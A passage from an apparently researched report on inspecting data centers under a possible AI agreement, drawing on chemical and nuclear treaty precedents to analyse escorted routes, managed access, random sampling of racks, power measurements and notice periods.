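The hosts cited explosives and radiation rules to limit each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. They offered two visits so that the whole team could see the building. The safety rules were part of the scenario, but the hosts also wanted short visits by small groups because these are easier to control. They barely mentioned the other restrictions, so the inspectors were surprised by them the next day.

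On the second day, the inspectors went through identity checks and searches, then more checks at the high-security area, and changed into protective clothing. Inside, they had to stay on prescribed walkways, away from the container and the walls. Covers hid other objects. The hosts supplied and operated all the equipment and added escorts inside the building. At the exit, the hosts kept the inspectors' notepads and returned only photocopies of the pages they had cleared.

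The two sides had never agreed on what "facility" meant. The inspectors took it to mean the room that held the container, while the hosts took it to mean the whole building, including the changing area. Changing clothes therefore counted toward the 75 minutes and took up a significant part of them. The two sides had also misunderstood each other about the building's purpose. The hosts had set it aside for inspections, and they would not reveal where they actually stored the bombs.

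One compromise worked fairly well. The hosts offered a selection of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random and took one away to test. The hosts carried the other set in a clear bag while the inspectors watched. The hosts then attached these seals to the container and allowed one inspector to step forward and check them. But both sides lost sight of the bag at times on the way, and the escorts struggled to manage the sealing even with their extra staff.

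The inspectors entered the building, saw the container and formally achieved the aims of the visit. But they could not identify possible diversion routes, because they had no drawings and could not explore the building or look into adjoining areas. They also found it hard to coordinate, because the host's limit divided the team between buildings. They were much less confident in their results than the inspectors in the cooperative exercises were.

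A data center host could easily copy these restrictions. Inspectors who had no floor plan and had to stay on a marked path might see every rack in the hall and still miss a back door through which staff could wheel out accelerators.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recommends long discussions before anyone visits a site, clear definitions and probably several visits. It also suggests that hosts reconsider why they classify each piece of information. A host might, for example, disclose part of a building's security layout and then change its security arrangements to compensate. The only protection the paper identifies against a host or an inspection team changing its behavior is clear procedures.

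### What role-players can show

These exercises are good at exposing faulty procedures. There were too few escorts, and the changing area used up the inspectors' time. Neither problem depended on cheating, and either could occur in a real inspection. An afternoon's rehearsal in a data center would probably reveal others, such as a door that needs two badges.

The exercises are weaker evidence that a cooperative host makes an inspection more accurate. The 2010 visit differed from the earlier ones in building, security rules and purpose, as well as in the host's attitude. The inspectors also reported how confident they felt, which does not measure how accurate they were. Nobody practiced evasion in 2008 or 2009, so these exercises cannot show how often inspectors would have caught cheating.

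Field Test 34 provides better evidence on that point, because the organizers knew which weapons were fake. Inspectors with the least access judged 48 percent of the weapons correctly, compared with 80 percent for those with the most. A mock inspection of a data center could use the same method. The host would hide undeclared accelerators in only some trials, and the organizers would count the inspectors' correct answers for each route.

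Delegates at a 2011 workshop on the project also warned that participants from other cultures and backgrounds might produce different results. Britain and Norway have since worked with King's College London to study how inspectors form their judgments, using exercises for students from six countries. The researchers distinguish confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions. Inspectors on an escorted tour can easily mistake one for the other, because they spend hours with the escorts and may see very little of the building.

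### Lessons from British trial inspections

Britain has also practiced inspections at chemical and military sites. Archie Hamilton (1990), a defense minister, told Parliament that officials had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites in two years. They wanted to find out whether the country could demonstrate compliance and still protect its security.

John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented the lessons of such trials at Tucker's workshop in 2002. His rule that some access is possible to any building suggests that a data center host should offer at least a short path into every room, perhaps for one inspector, before declaring it closed. An escort with a polished commentary and a fixed order of stops could easily make inspectors feel led, as inspectors did in the British trials. Letting them choose which aisle to walk first would be a small concession by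 the host.

Walker advised hosts to meet the inspectors twice a day to discuss problems and, when they do not know an answer, to find it out instead of giving a wrong or incomplete one. He also recommended using paperwork that the law already requires. For a data center, that might include building permits and fire-safety plans, which the operator prepared for other purposes and would find harder to falsify for an inspection.

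He advised inspectors to set priorities, keep a steady pace, look for anomalies and not let their equipment distract them from the mission. That is a danger in a data hall, where a team could spend its whole visit reading serial numbers and never look behind the last row.

### A route through the example hall

Suppose the 400 racks in the example hall are each 0.6 meters wide and 1.2 meters deep, and all the aisles are 1.2 meters wide. Each row of 20 racks is then 12 meters long. The rows face each other in pairs, so inspectors can see the front of every rack from ten cold aisles. If they go up one cold aisle and down the next, they walk 120 meters in the aisles and about 43 meters between them. Even at a slow half-meter per second, this takes only five and a half minutes.

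Looking at the racks takes longer. If the host allows 75 minutes, as in 2010, and entry checks take 20 of them, the inspectors have 55 minutes in the hall, or about eight seconds per rack. That is enough time for an inspector to compare a rack's position and number with the plan and perhaps recognize the servers. If each rack holds eight servers and reading one tag takes ten seconds, the group could read the tags on only 41 racks. To see the backs as well, the group would have to walk through the hot aisles, leaving about four seconds for each side of a rack.

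The table shows what changes under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Racks per group | Minutes in the hall | Seconds per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, one visit | 400 | 55 | 8 |
| One group, with entry checks outside the 75 minutes | 400 | 75 | 11 |
| Two visits, each covering half the rows | 200 | 55 | 16.5 |
| One visit, split into two pairs | 200 | 55 | 16.5 |
| Two visits, each split into two pairs | 100 | 55 | 33 |
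| One group, five rows only | 100 | 55 | 33 |

The easiest improvement is to count the inspection time from when inspectors reach the door of the hall, which would also prevent the dispute of 2010. Two visits, each covering half the hall, would double the time per rack. However, the host could move machines into the half already inspected, so someone would have to watch the doors and aisles between visits. Splitting the group avoids this problem but requires more escorts. If each pair of inspectors needs one escort for security and one for technical questions, two pairs need four escorts.

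Inspecting fewer rows gives inspectors more time per rack but leaves most of the hall unseen. If the 20 doubtful racks fill one row, five rows chosen at random would include it only a quarter of the time, and a guilty host choosing the five rows would always leave it out.

For a single group, a quick look at everything followed by a few longer stops is probably the best use of 75 minutes:

1. **Minutes 0–20:** The inspectors show identification, hand in their devices and receive notepads and a floor plan.
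2. **Minutes 20–25:** They stand at the end of the rows, count them and mark the doors on the plan.
3. **Minutes 25–40:** They walk the ten cold aisles, with just over two seconds per rack.
4. **Minutes 40–70:** They return to six racks of their choice and spend five minutes at each.
5. **Minutes 70–75:** They check the doors again and leave the way they came in.

The host would review the notes afterwards, outside the 75 minutes.

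### How inspectors can test a route

A good escorted route depends on an accurate floor plan. According to Tucker's workshop summary, the host of a chemical challenge inspection must provide a map or sketch to scale showing all structures on the site. In a data center, the plan of rooms and racks should also mark every door.

Inspectors can then look for missing space. With the aisles in front and behind, a row of 20 racks takes up a strip 12 meters long and 3.6 meters wide. The ten pairs of rows and their aisles make the example hall about 48 meters long. If the host hid the last row behind a false wall, the visible part would be 3.6 meters shorter, which inspectors could easily detect with a tape measure. If the host banned tape measures, they could count floor tiles and find six missing, at 60 centimeters per tile.

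A careful host would also draw the false wall on the plan. Inspectors should therefore add up the lengths of the rooms and the thickness of the walls between them, and compare the total with the building's outside length, which they can measure themselves or take from a satellite image. To measure the inside, they need access to both ends of the building, so a route confined to one hall is not enough. The UK-Norway Initiative prefers buildings that inspectors can walk around, because a mound of earth against a wall may hide a cavity.

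The inspectors in the 2009 exercise concluded that drawings would probably not show enough three-dimensional detail. In a data hall, drawings might leave out space under a raised floor or above a ceiling, so inspectors should ask to lift a few floor tiles and ceiling panels. Even a gap too shallow for racks could hold power cables and coolant pipes leading to a hidden room.

Inspectors can quickly check a hall against its plan by counting doors. Each door in the hall should appear on the plan, and the room behind it should match its label. An escort can open a door marked "storage" and let inspectors look in from the threshold. If a door on the plan is missing from the wall, the host may have sealed off a room, or the plan may be out of date.

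Checks during construction could prevent many of these arguments. Inspectors could see where the cables and pipes go before the builders close the walls, and keep an agreed plan of them for later visits. They would have to return after each major renovation, and it would be too late to do this for existing buildings.

Inspectors need the right to leave the escorted route. In chemical challenge inspections, the host may propose routes and times, but the team does not have to accept them. In routine inspections in Britain, according to UKNA, the two sides agree on a plan and can change it at any time. An AI agreement could let inspectors leave the route twice per visit, for up to five minutes each time, to go to any door or aisle on the floor plan. An escort could go ahead to cover a screen or label, but one inspector should keep the door in sight while the team waits.

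Two such departures would take ten of the 55 minutes in the example hall, so the group could examine four racks closely instead of six. This is probably a good trade for inspectors looking for undeclared clusters, because the room behind a single unexpected door could hold more accelerators than two racks.

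## Showing that covered equipment is innocent

If inspectors find a covered rack or a closed door on their route, the host must give them evidence that what is hidden has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Chemical inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method that might settle the question, and a similar order makes sense in a data hall. No treaty applies these methods to AI hardware, so the data center examples below are extrapolations.

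### Looking in, lifting a cover and sending one person

Under paragraph 50 of the chemical weapons rules, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a host can, for example, remove part of a cover or let inspectors look into a closed space from the entrance.

Looking in from the entrance works well if the forbidden item is too large to miss. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe used this method for vehicles that looked like armored troop carriers but that the host said were something else. Under *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside to check that the vehicle could not carry an infantry squad. The host could keep sensitive equipment covered, presumably because a cover over a radio does not hide whether there is room for soldiers.

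Inspectors standing at the door of a data center's "battery room" could see whether it contained racks but not what was in the racks, so this method is better for checking rooms than for checking computers.

Lifting part of a cover can show what is in a rack, but the treaty leaves this to the host, and a guilty host would uncover only harmless equipment. Suppose the host says that a covered rack holds eight storage servers, but one of them contains accelerators. If inspectors pick one server at random to uncover, they have a one in eight chance of finding the accelerators, or one in four if they pick two. An AI agreement should therefore let inspectors choose which part to uncover.

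The host could still limit what inspectors see. At Colossus, each accelerator server has nine network links, so a narrow opening that shows only the sockets might let them tell it from a storage server. The host would not have to reveal the circuit boards or the cooling parts.

If even a partial view would reveal too much, one inspector can go in alone, so that the host exposes its design to one person instead of four. The two sides could agree on the question beforehand, such as whether any server in the rack contains accelerators, and allow the inspector to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". If an inspector overlooks one disguised server in five, a second inspector who goes in separately would reduce the misses to one in 25. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because a good disguise may fool both.

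### Opening a random sample

Checking 400 racks in any of these ways would take a long time and expose many secrets. Random selective access reduces both the time and the exposure, because inspectors see only a sample that they choose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests a version for AI chips in which inspectors select a random sample by identifier, the operator gives them access to those chips, and the inspectors check the chips for tampering.

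The mathematics is that of drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Suppose a hall has N racks, K of them contain undeclared accelerators, and inspectors open n. They miss the violation only if every rack they open is one of the N − K innocent ones, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table gives the results for the example hall, where N is 400.

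| Undeclared racks (K) | 6 opened | 30 opened | 55 opened | Openings needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 80% | 95% | 55 |
| 10 | 14% | 55% | 78% | 103 |
| 5 | 7% | 32% | 52% | 180 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 14% | 380 |

Checking a sample is likely to reveal a large violation but very likely to miss a small one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about audits of private data. If auditors check a tenth of the items, they have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad item when there are fifty, but only a 10 percent chance when there is just one.

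The escorted visit described earlier left time to open six racks at five minutes each. If inspectors picked those six at random, they would probably miss all 20 undeclared racks. At the same pace, opening 30 would take two and a half hours, and opening 55 would take more than four and a half. Both are too long for a 75-minute visit but fit easily within the 84 hours of a chemical challenge inspection.

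A single undeclared rack may also matter. With about 80 accelerators, it would be well above the size at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a cluster to be declared. Under the assumptions used earlier for the example hall, it could reach the draft's banned training total in about five months. Inspectors who opened 30 random racks each month would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it in five visits. For limits that low, a host would have to let inspectors check every rack in some way.

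Inspectors can improve the draw without opening more racks by choosing one at random from each of the 20 rows. They are then certain to catch a host that has filled a whole row with undeclared accelerators. If the host has instead put one undeclared rack in each row, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 65 percent for 20 racks drawn at random from the whole hall. Any other arrangement of the 20 undeclared racks is easier to find. Opening every rack in one randomly chosen row would find a filled row only 5 percent of the time.

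Random selective access limits how many secrets inspectors see, but it cannot guarantee that they won't see a particular one. In the earlier example, 12 of the 400 racks contained a secret custom server. If inspectors open 30 racks at random, there is a 61 percent chance that they will open at least one of those 12.

### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if inspectors choose the racks after the host can no longer rearrange them. Nobody should be able to influence the draw either. Karamuk and colleagues propose that the data's owner register a digital fingerprint of every item before a public source of random numbers picks the sample. In a data hall, both sides could sign a numbered list of racks and then pick from it by rolling ten-sided dice in front of each other.

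A host that can secretly redraw the random sample can improve its chances of avoiding detection. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, auditors inspect a tenth of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. A cheating host has a 35 percent chance of escaping detection with one draw, but an 88 percent chance if it can make five draws and present the one that suits it best.

Refusals could have a similar effect in an inspection. A sample of 30 racks would contain, on average, only 1.5 of the 20 undeclared ones. If the host could declare one or two of the sampled racks "unsafe to open" and offer replacements, it would often escape detection. Karamuk and colleagues treat a selected item that the owner does not reveal as a failed audit. Inspectors should likewise count a refused rack as unresolved and not draw another in its place.

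The racks must also belong to one comparable class. If the host keeps its 12 custom racks out of the draw, they become a separate class, and a guilty host would put undeclared accelerators in them. Inspectors should accept the exception only if they can check all 12 another way, such as by sending one inspector to each.

The list must be complete as well. If twenty racks are hidden behind a false wall and left off the list, inspectors cannot select them, no matter how many of the others they open. Karamuk and colleagues point out that, with data too, a sample can reveal the quality of the items on a list but cannot prove that the owner left nothing out. Inspectors therefore have to compare the list with the floor plan and the building before they draw the sample.

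Finally, the formula assumes that inspectors recognize the violation when they open the right rack. They may not, since storage servers can look much like computing servers. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which deals with inspecting satellites for nuclear warheads, allows for this with an approximation for small samples:

chance of missing everything ≈ (1 − d × n ÷ N)<sup>K</sup>

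Here d is the chance that an inspector recognizes a violation on seeing it. If d is one half, opening 55 racks in the example hall gives a 76 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent. Inspectors would have to open about 110 racks to get back to 95 percent.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to chips that occasionally save records of their work. The chance that a sampled chip reveals a forbidden training run is the share of chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved a record during the run.

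The same problem affects the search for hidden sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections it would take to find covert groups of chips within two years. In one scenario with groups of 16 chips, inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year if they always recognized a group when they visited its site, and 48,000 if they recognized it half the time. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

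### Five rooms out of fifteen

The laboratory visit in the fictional scenario at Tucker's 2002 workshop shows how a host can misuse random selection. Inspectors could enter only five of the 15 rooms, drawn at random by room number. All five were empty and dimly lit, and the hosts then cited the draw to keep the team out of the apparent high-security area.

If one of the 15 rooms was illicit, the inspectors had a one in three chance of entering it. If two were illicit, they had a 57 percent chance of entering at least one. To have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a single illicit room, they would have had to enter all 15, since entering 14 would have given them only a 93 percent chance.

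According to Tucker's summary, some participants thought this was probably an inappropriate use of the method, even though the fictional inspectors had agreed to it. Random selection works best when the spaces look identical from outside and serve the same purpose, as with a row of storage bunkers. Rooms in a laboratory differ, and an illicit activity may need only one of them. A purely random draw is also as likely to select an empty office as a guarded room, so inspectors cannot act on what they have noticed.

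Several participants would have preferred an informed choice, in which inspectors first walk through the whole building with the doors open and then select five rooms to examine closely. This seems closer to the treaty, which refers to inspectors selecting a number or percentage of buildings "of their choice" and does not require them to choose at random.

The racks in a large data hall are more like the bunkers, so a random draw suits them. The rooms around the hall, such as a workshop, a storeroom and a network room, are more like the laboratory. They have different purposes, so inspectors should look inside all of them before deciding which to search.

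An informed choice can also reduce the number of racks inspectors need to open. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes how inspectors can use known characteristics of items to set each item's chance of being inspected. Suppose that during a first walk through the example hall, inspectors notice 100 racks with unusually many network cables. If all 20 undeclared racks are among them, opening 13 of the 100 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Without that clue, inspectors would need to open 55 racks from the whole hall for the same chance.

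Inspectors would find nothing in the 13 openings if the clue were wrong, or if the host knew what they look for and hid the accelerators elsewhere. They could guard against this by also opening 30 racks chosen at random from the other 300. They would then have at least an 89 percent chance of finding a violation involving 20 racks, even if their suspicion was entirely wrong.

### Measuring a rack without opening it

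If the host will not open a rack, inspectors may be able to measure it from outside. Weapons inspectors have taken this kind of measurement for decades. Under the START treaty, they checked the number and type of declared items and confirmed that there were no others. According to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*, they used size criteria from the treaty's inspection rules. FAS's *Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures* also lists annexes with procedures for measuring missiles and using radiation detectors.

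*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from another treaty, on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned Russia's SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside but had different warheads. The paper says that physical measurements, which experts on both sides could check, made it possible to tell the two apart, and argues that AI has no equivalent. But it is discussing how to predict whether an AI system will cause harm. Checking whether a rack contains accelerators is simpler, and physical measurements can help.

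Dimensions are nearly useless, because racks of ordinary computers and racks of accelerators can be the same size. Weight is not much better, because a rack full of disks can also be very heavy, and staff would normally have to shut a rack down and disconnect it to weigh it. At most, inspectors could compare racks that the host says are identical.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a way to make such comparisons. Inspectors first measure a genuine reference object, the "golden copy", and then measure the hidden object under the same conditions while both sides watch. A statistical test that the treaty negotiators have agreed on in advance determines whether the two match. To build trust in the instruments, the inspectors might supply several copies of each. The host would take apart all but two to check them, and both sides would use the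 remaining pair interchangeably.

In a data hall, inspectors could choose one of the racks that the host lists as storage, open it fully and use it as the reference. They would then compare its power use with that of the covered storage racks. The inspectors and the host would have to agree beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, because otherwise the host could explain away any reading it disliked.

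Power is the most useful of these measurements, since an AI rack uses at least ten times as much as an ordinary one. A rack that draws 10 kilowatts can run at most about eight accelerators at full power. But a guilty host could switch the accelerators off for the visit, so inspectors should also check the circuit breaker and cables. If these cannot safely carry more than 10 kilowatts, a low reading is more convincing, though someone could rewire the rack later.

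A meter that records for longer may also show what kind of work accelerators do. During a training run, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this rhythm. In simulations, it found at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When the operator used the most effective disguise, the method often failed with five minutes of recording but found at least 87 percent of runs with a day of recording. The meter could be at the input to a rack or a whole building, where inspectors would see no hardware secrets. But the method has not been tested on measurements from a real data center, and other machines with a similar rhythm could cause false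 alarms.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, though from only one accelerator. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded the current during permitted work, and a program then flagged any current that looked different. During a day of testing, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within about three seconds. The probe has to be at the accelerator, so someone must open the server to install it. The initial recording must also contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the program could later miss hidden training.

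Measuring the total amount of computing is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power measurements alone give only a weak bound on it, because the energy needed for each operation varies. Inspectors can therefore use a power reading to support the claim that a covered rack contains few working accelerators, but not to prove that a rack full of accelerators stayed within a computing limit.

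Inspectors can also check chips without seeing inside a rack if staff take the chips out. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government ask foreign owners of American chips to send in a random selection of them, identified by serial number. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to get each chip to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office. An inspection could work similarly, with staff bringing the chosen chips to a table outside the hall, where inspectors would check that they were genuine. This would test whether the declared chips exist, but it would not find undeclared ones, because inspectors can only request chips whose serial numbers they know.

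### Do inspectors gain anything from managed access?

Inspectors learn less from any of these methods than from opening every rack. According to Tucker's summary, people often wrongly present managed access as a "panacea" for the conflict between inspection and secrecy, when only the host asks for it and it offers the inspectors "few if any benefits". The example hall supports this criticism. With full access and enough time, competent inspectors would almost certainly find 20 undeclared racks, but if they open a sample of 30 racks, they have a one in five chance of missing all 20.

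Defenders of managed access reply that, without it, hosts would refuse to let inspectors in. The Soviet position in the 1963 test-ban talks and the American drug companies' lobbying in the 1990s, both described earlier, are some evidence for this. They show that hosts resist inspection when they have secrets to protect, but not that covers and sampling would have changed the hosts' minds.

The reply is most persuasive for an honest host with valuable secrets, such as a company that has designed its own accelerators, and weaker for a guilty one. The workshop summary predicts that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that contained clear proof, because refusing would do it less political damage than being caught.

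Managed access can still help inspectors in that case, because it makes a refusal harder to excuse. A host that could comply only by revealing everything could plausibly cite trade secrets as its reason for refusing. That explanation is much less believable if the host could have covered the racks, admitted one inspector or offered power readings, and rejected all three options.

A guilty host may also accept managed access to look cooperative, like the fictional state that opened five empty rooms. Inspectors can guard against this by refusing a managed-access technique, since the host needs their agreement to use one. They may also propose techniques themselves. An AI agreement should keep both rights, because without them the host alone could decide how much evidence is enough.

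### What to report when doubt remains

Some covered racks will remain unexplained when the inspectors leave. Under the chemical rules, an inspection report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received and how far this allowed them to do their job. The inspectors provide the facts, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, decides how to respond.

This division of labor protects inspectors from having to declare a host innocent. In the workshop's scenario, inspectors still had unanswered questions but had found no banned chemicals, so the accused state argued that the inspection was abusive and demanded compensation. Tucker's summary warns that a failure to find definitive proof does not necessarily mean that the country is complying. It also advises inspectors to document everything they do so that they can show they were thorough.

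A report on the example hall should give the result and the chance that the inspection would have missed a violation. It might state that inspectors opened 30 of 400 racks at random and found no undeclared accelerators. They would have had an 80 percent chance of finding a violation involving 20 racks, but only a 7.5 percent chance if it involved one.

The probability that the host is innocent also depends on how strong the suspicion was before the visit, so it is not simply 80 percent. Someone who thought a violation of 20 racks was as likely as no violation should now put its probability at about 17 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should now put it at about 2 percent. The report should leave this judgment to the governments, which may have other evidence.

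Racks excluded from the draw need a separate entry in the report. If the host kept 40 racks closed and inspectors sampled the other 360, the sample provides no evidence about the 40, which could include all 20 undeclared racks. For each closed rack, the report should give the host's reason, the alternatives it offered and any measurements inspectors took. It should distinguish racks for which there is other supporting evidence from racks that nobody has checked. Avellar and Grunewald would also have inspectors list discrepancies, record the company's explanations or proposed corrections, and recommend any further review.

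The host should see the draft report, as under the chemical rules, so it can correct factual errors and point out secrets. Chemical inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office, and they do not have to accept the host's changes. Details that would reveal what is in a covered rack can go into a confidential annex, but the number of unchecked racks should stay in the main report.

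Under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, the host must switch off AI hardware if the agreement's technical body decides that the available methods cannot provide enough assurance about how it is being used. Inspectors or other approved means would then verify that the hardware stays off. If applied to single racks, this rule would give an honest host a strong reason to offer better evidence, since each unexplained rack in the example hall would leave about $1 million of equipment idle.

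## Preparation time and the room it leaves for concealment

Inspectors can check only what is still in the hall when they arrive. A host needs some warning to cover its racks, find escorts and call its customers, but a dishonest one can use the same time to remove evidence. The notice period runs from when the host learns that inspectors want to see a site until they enter it. Under the chemical and nuclear rules, it ranges from five days to none.

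### Deadlines for a challenge inspection

Under the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host must receive the location of the suspected site at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due at the "point of entry", normally an airport. No later than 12 hours after they land, it must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It has 36 hours from their landing to bring them to the site's perimeter. If the two sides still disagree about where the perimeter runs, they may negotiate there for another 72 hours. Together, these periods last 108 hours, the treaty's limit for letting the inspectors in. With the 12 hours before landing, a host can have 120 hours, or five days, between the minimum notice and the inspectors' entry.

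The process is faster at sites that the state has already declared, because their boundaries are on file. If the requested area lies within the declared perimeter, the host must get the inspectors there within 24 hours after they land. At most declared sites, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may then take no more than three hours.

The table counts the hours from the notice and assumes that the inspectors land exactly 12 hours after it.

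| Latest time for each step | Undeclared site | Most declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors land | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits themselves | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| Inspectors enter | 120 hours | 39 hours |

If an AI agreement copied these rules, a host would have up to 39 hours to prepare a declared data hall and up to 120 hours to prepare a suspected secret one. The longer timetable makes sense for an innocent company that has never dealt with inspectors, but it also gives the most time to a host with a secret cluster.

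A guilty host may have even longer, because news of the request can reach it before the official notice does. A request for a chemical inspection goes to every member of the Executive Council, and according to Tucker's summary of the 2002 workshop, it is unrealistic to expect the accused state not to hear of it. In the workshop's fictional scenario, the United States submits its request about 20 hours before the accused state receives the notice. The request does not reveal the exact location, but a violator knows where its own violation is. The AI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has a similar weakness, because the United States and China would sit on the council that votes on each request.

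### Shorter notice in nuclear inspections

Article 4 of the Model Additional Protocol, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, requires at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. The minimum falls to two hours if inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or a design check and want to see another place there. In exceptional circumstances, it may be even less. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit.

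The protocol also requires a state to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so a visa application need not reveal that a visit is coming. But the IAEA must normally let the state explain an inconsistency before requesting access, which tells the state what the inspectors suspect. The IAEA can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, as it often would in a search for hidden accelerators.

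Complementary access takes place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. A data center runs day and night, so an AI agreement would have to define these hours. If they were 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, a notice sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday would give the host 64 hours before inspectors could enter. Inspectors could avoid this by sending notices early in the week.

The IAEA may carry out some of its routine nuclear inspections unannounced, following the principle of random sampling, although it tells states in general terms when to expect inspections. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) acknowledges that states may struggle to arrange escorts for these visits. The inspectors may go ahead anyway, and the escorts must not delay them.

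The company that runs a site may get less warning than its government. Under *Notification, duration and frequency of complementary access*, a rule of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the IAEA notifies the government, and BIS then informs the site as soon as possible. If the site does not consent within four hours, BIS seeks a warrant. BIS offers to send an advance team to help the site prepare, but says this help may be limited when the IAEA gives only 24 hours' notice. An honest company may therefore have less time to prepare than a government that is itself hiding something, which can use all 24 hours.

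### Doubts at the 2002 workshop

The experts at Tucker's workshop examined how a host could exploit the chemical inspection deadlines, but did not settle what the 108-hour limit means. The treaty requires the host to provide access "as soon as possible" and in any case within 108 hours, which seems to set an outer limit. Tucker's summary calls the period both a right and a guideline, and notes that the US Department of Defense considers it an absolute right, a controversial view. A host may need some of the time to get a suitable map and protect secrets.

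In the scenario, the accused state takes all 108 hours, although the two sides agree on the perimeter after 28. The inspectors reach the area five hours later and wait outside for about three days. A host can also delay inspectors through legitimate formalities. It may keep the first inspectors at the airport until the rest of the team lands, and then spend four to six hours checking all their equipment.

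Until inspectors reach the perimeter, the host keeps the only record of what leaves. According to the summary, the organization that runs the inspections considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". A host that is smuggling out evidence can leave a truck off its list. It would be better for the host to let a few inspectors go ahead and watch the exits, which the treaty permits. The workshop recommended an advance team with one person for each entrance, plus one more.

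Even inspectors at the gate may not search people or private cars leaving the site. In one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums. This gap would be more serious at a data center, because an accelerator fits easily into a car. If staff put 40 accelerators in each car, they would need 40 carloads to remove all 1,600 from the 20 doubtful racks. Over five days with three shift changes a day, fewer than three cars would have to leave at each shift change.

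A host can also propose a larger perimeter than the one in the request. The larger area must include all of the original one and should be closely related to it, but it gives the host more places to hide things. The workshop summary warns that this could "dilute" the search. At a site with eight buildings, like the one in Abilene, staff could wheel racks from one hall to another without passing an inspector. The treaty's perimeter has to run at least ten meters outside any building, so inspectors stationed there could not see what moved through an indoor corridor. An AI agreement should also let inspectors watch the doors of the suspected hall.

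### A simple model of notice

Three quantities determine whether a notice period is suitable. P is the time an honest host needs to prepare, C is the time a violator needs to hide a particular violation, and N is the notice. A good notice period satisfies:

P ≤ N < C

Suppose the host of the example hall wants to cover all 400 racks. If each takes six minutes and ten crews work at once, P is four hours. A guilty host also wants to remove the 20 racks of undeclared accelerators. If each takes 45 minutes and two crews work at once, C is 7.5 hours. Six hours' notice would then give an honest host time to cover the racks without giving a guilty host time to remove the accelerators. With 24 hours' notice, the guilty host could finish removing them.

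By the same figures, the chemical timetable leaves far too much time for concealment. Two crews could remove all 20 racks before the inspectors landed, and more than 16 hours before the host had to start recording departing vehicles. In 120 hours, they could remove 320 racks.

The result depends on the number of crews, which a violator can increase. In the last column of the table, the honest host keeps ready-made covers in the hall and needs only two minutes per rack, which reduces P to 80 minutes.

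| Crews removing racks | Time to remove 20 racks (C) | Suitable notice if P is 4 hours | Suitable notice if P is 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 hours | 4 to 7.5 hours | 80 minutes to 7.5 hours |
| 3 | 5 hours | 4 to 5 hours | 80 minutes to 5 hours |
| 4 | 3.75 hours | None | 80 minutes to 3.75 hours |
| 10 | 1.5 hours | None | 80 to 90 minutes |

All these times are illustrative, because nobody seems to have published figures for how quickly a crew can remove racks of accelerators. The nearest evidence concerns single chips. Avellar and Grunewald argue that taking chips out of working servers on request would not be a significant burden, because data centers already replace faulty ones. But the American supercomputing center they cite replaced only about five chips a year, which doesn't show how fast staff could clear a row.

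Negotiators could use a test hall to measure how long it takes to cover racks and how long it takes to remove them. A host that wants a long notice period has a reason to do both slowly, so the inspectors' own technicians should carry out the removal test.

Even when N < C, a violator may complete most of the concealment, though not all of it. In six hours, two crews could remove 16 of the 20 racks. Inspectors would notice 16 gaps, but if the host had filled them with ordinary racks, inspectors who opened 30 racks at random would have only a 27 percent chance of finding at least one of the remaining four.

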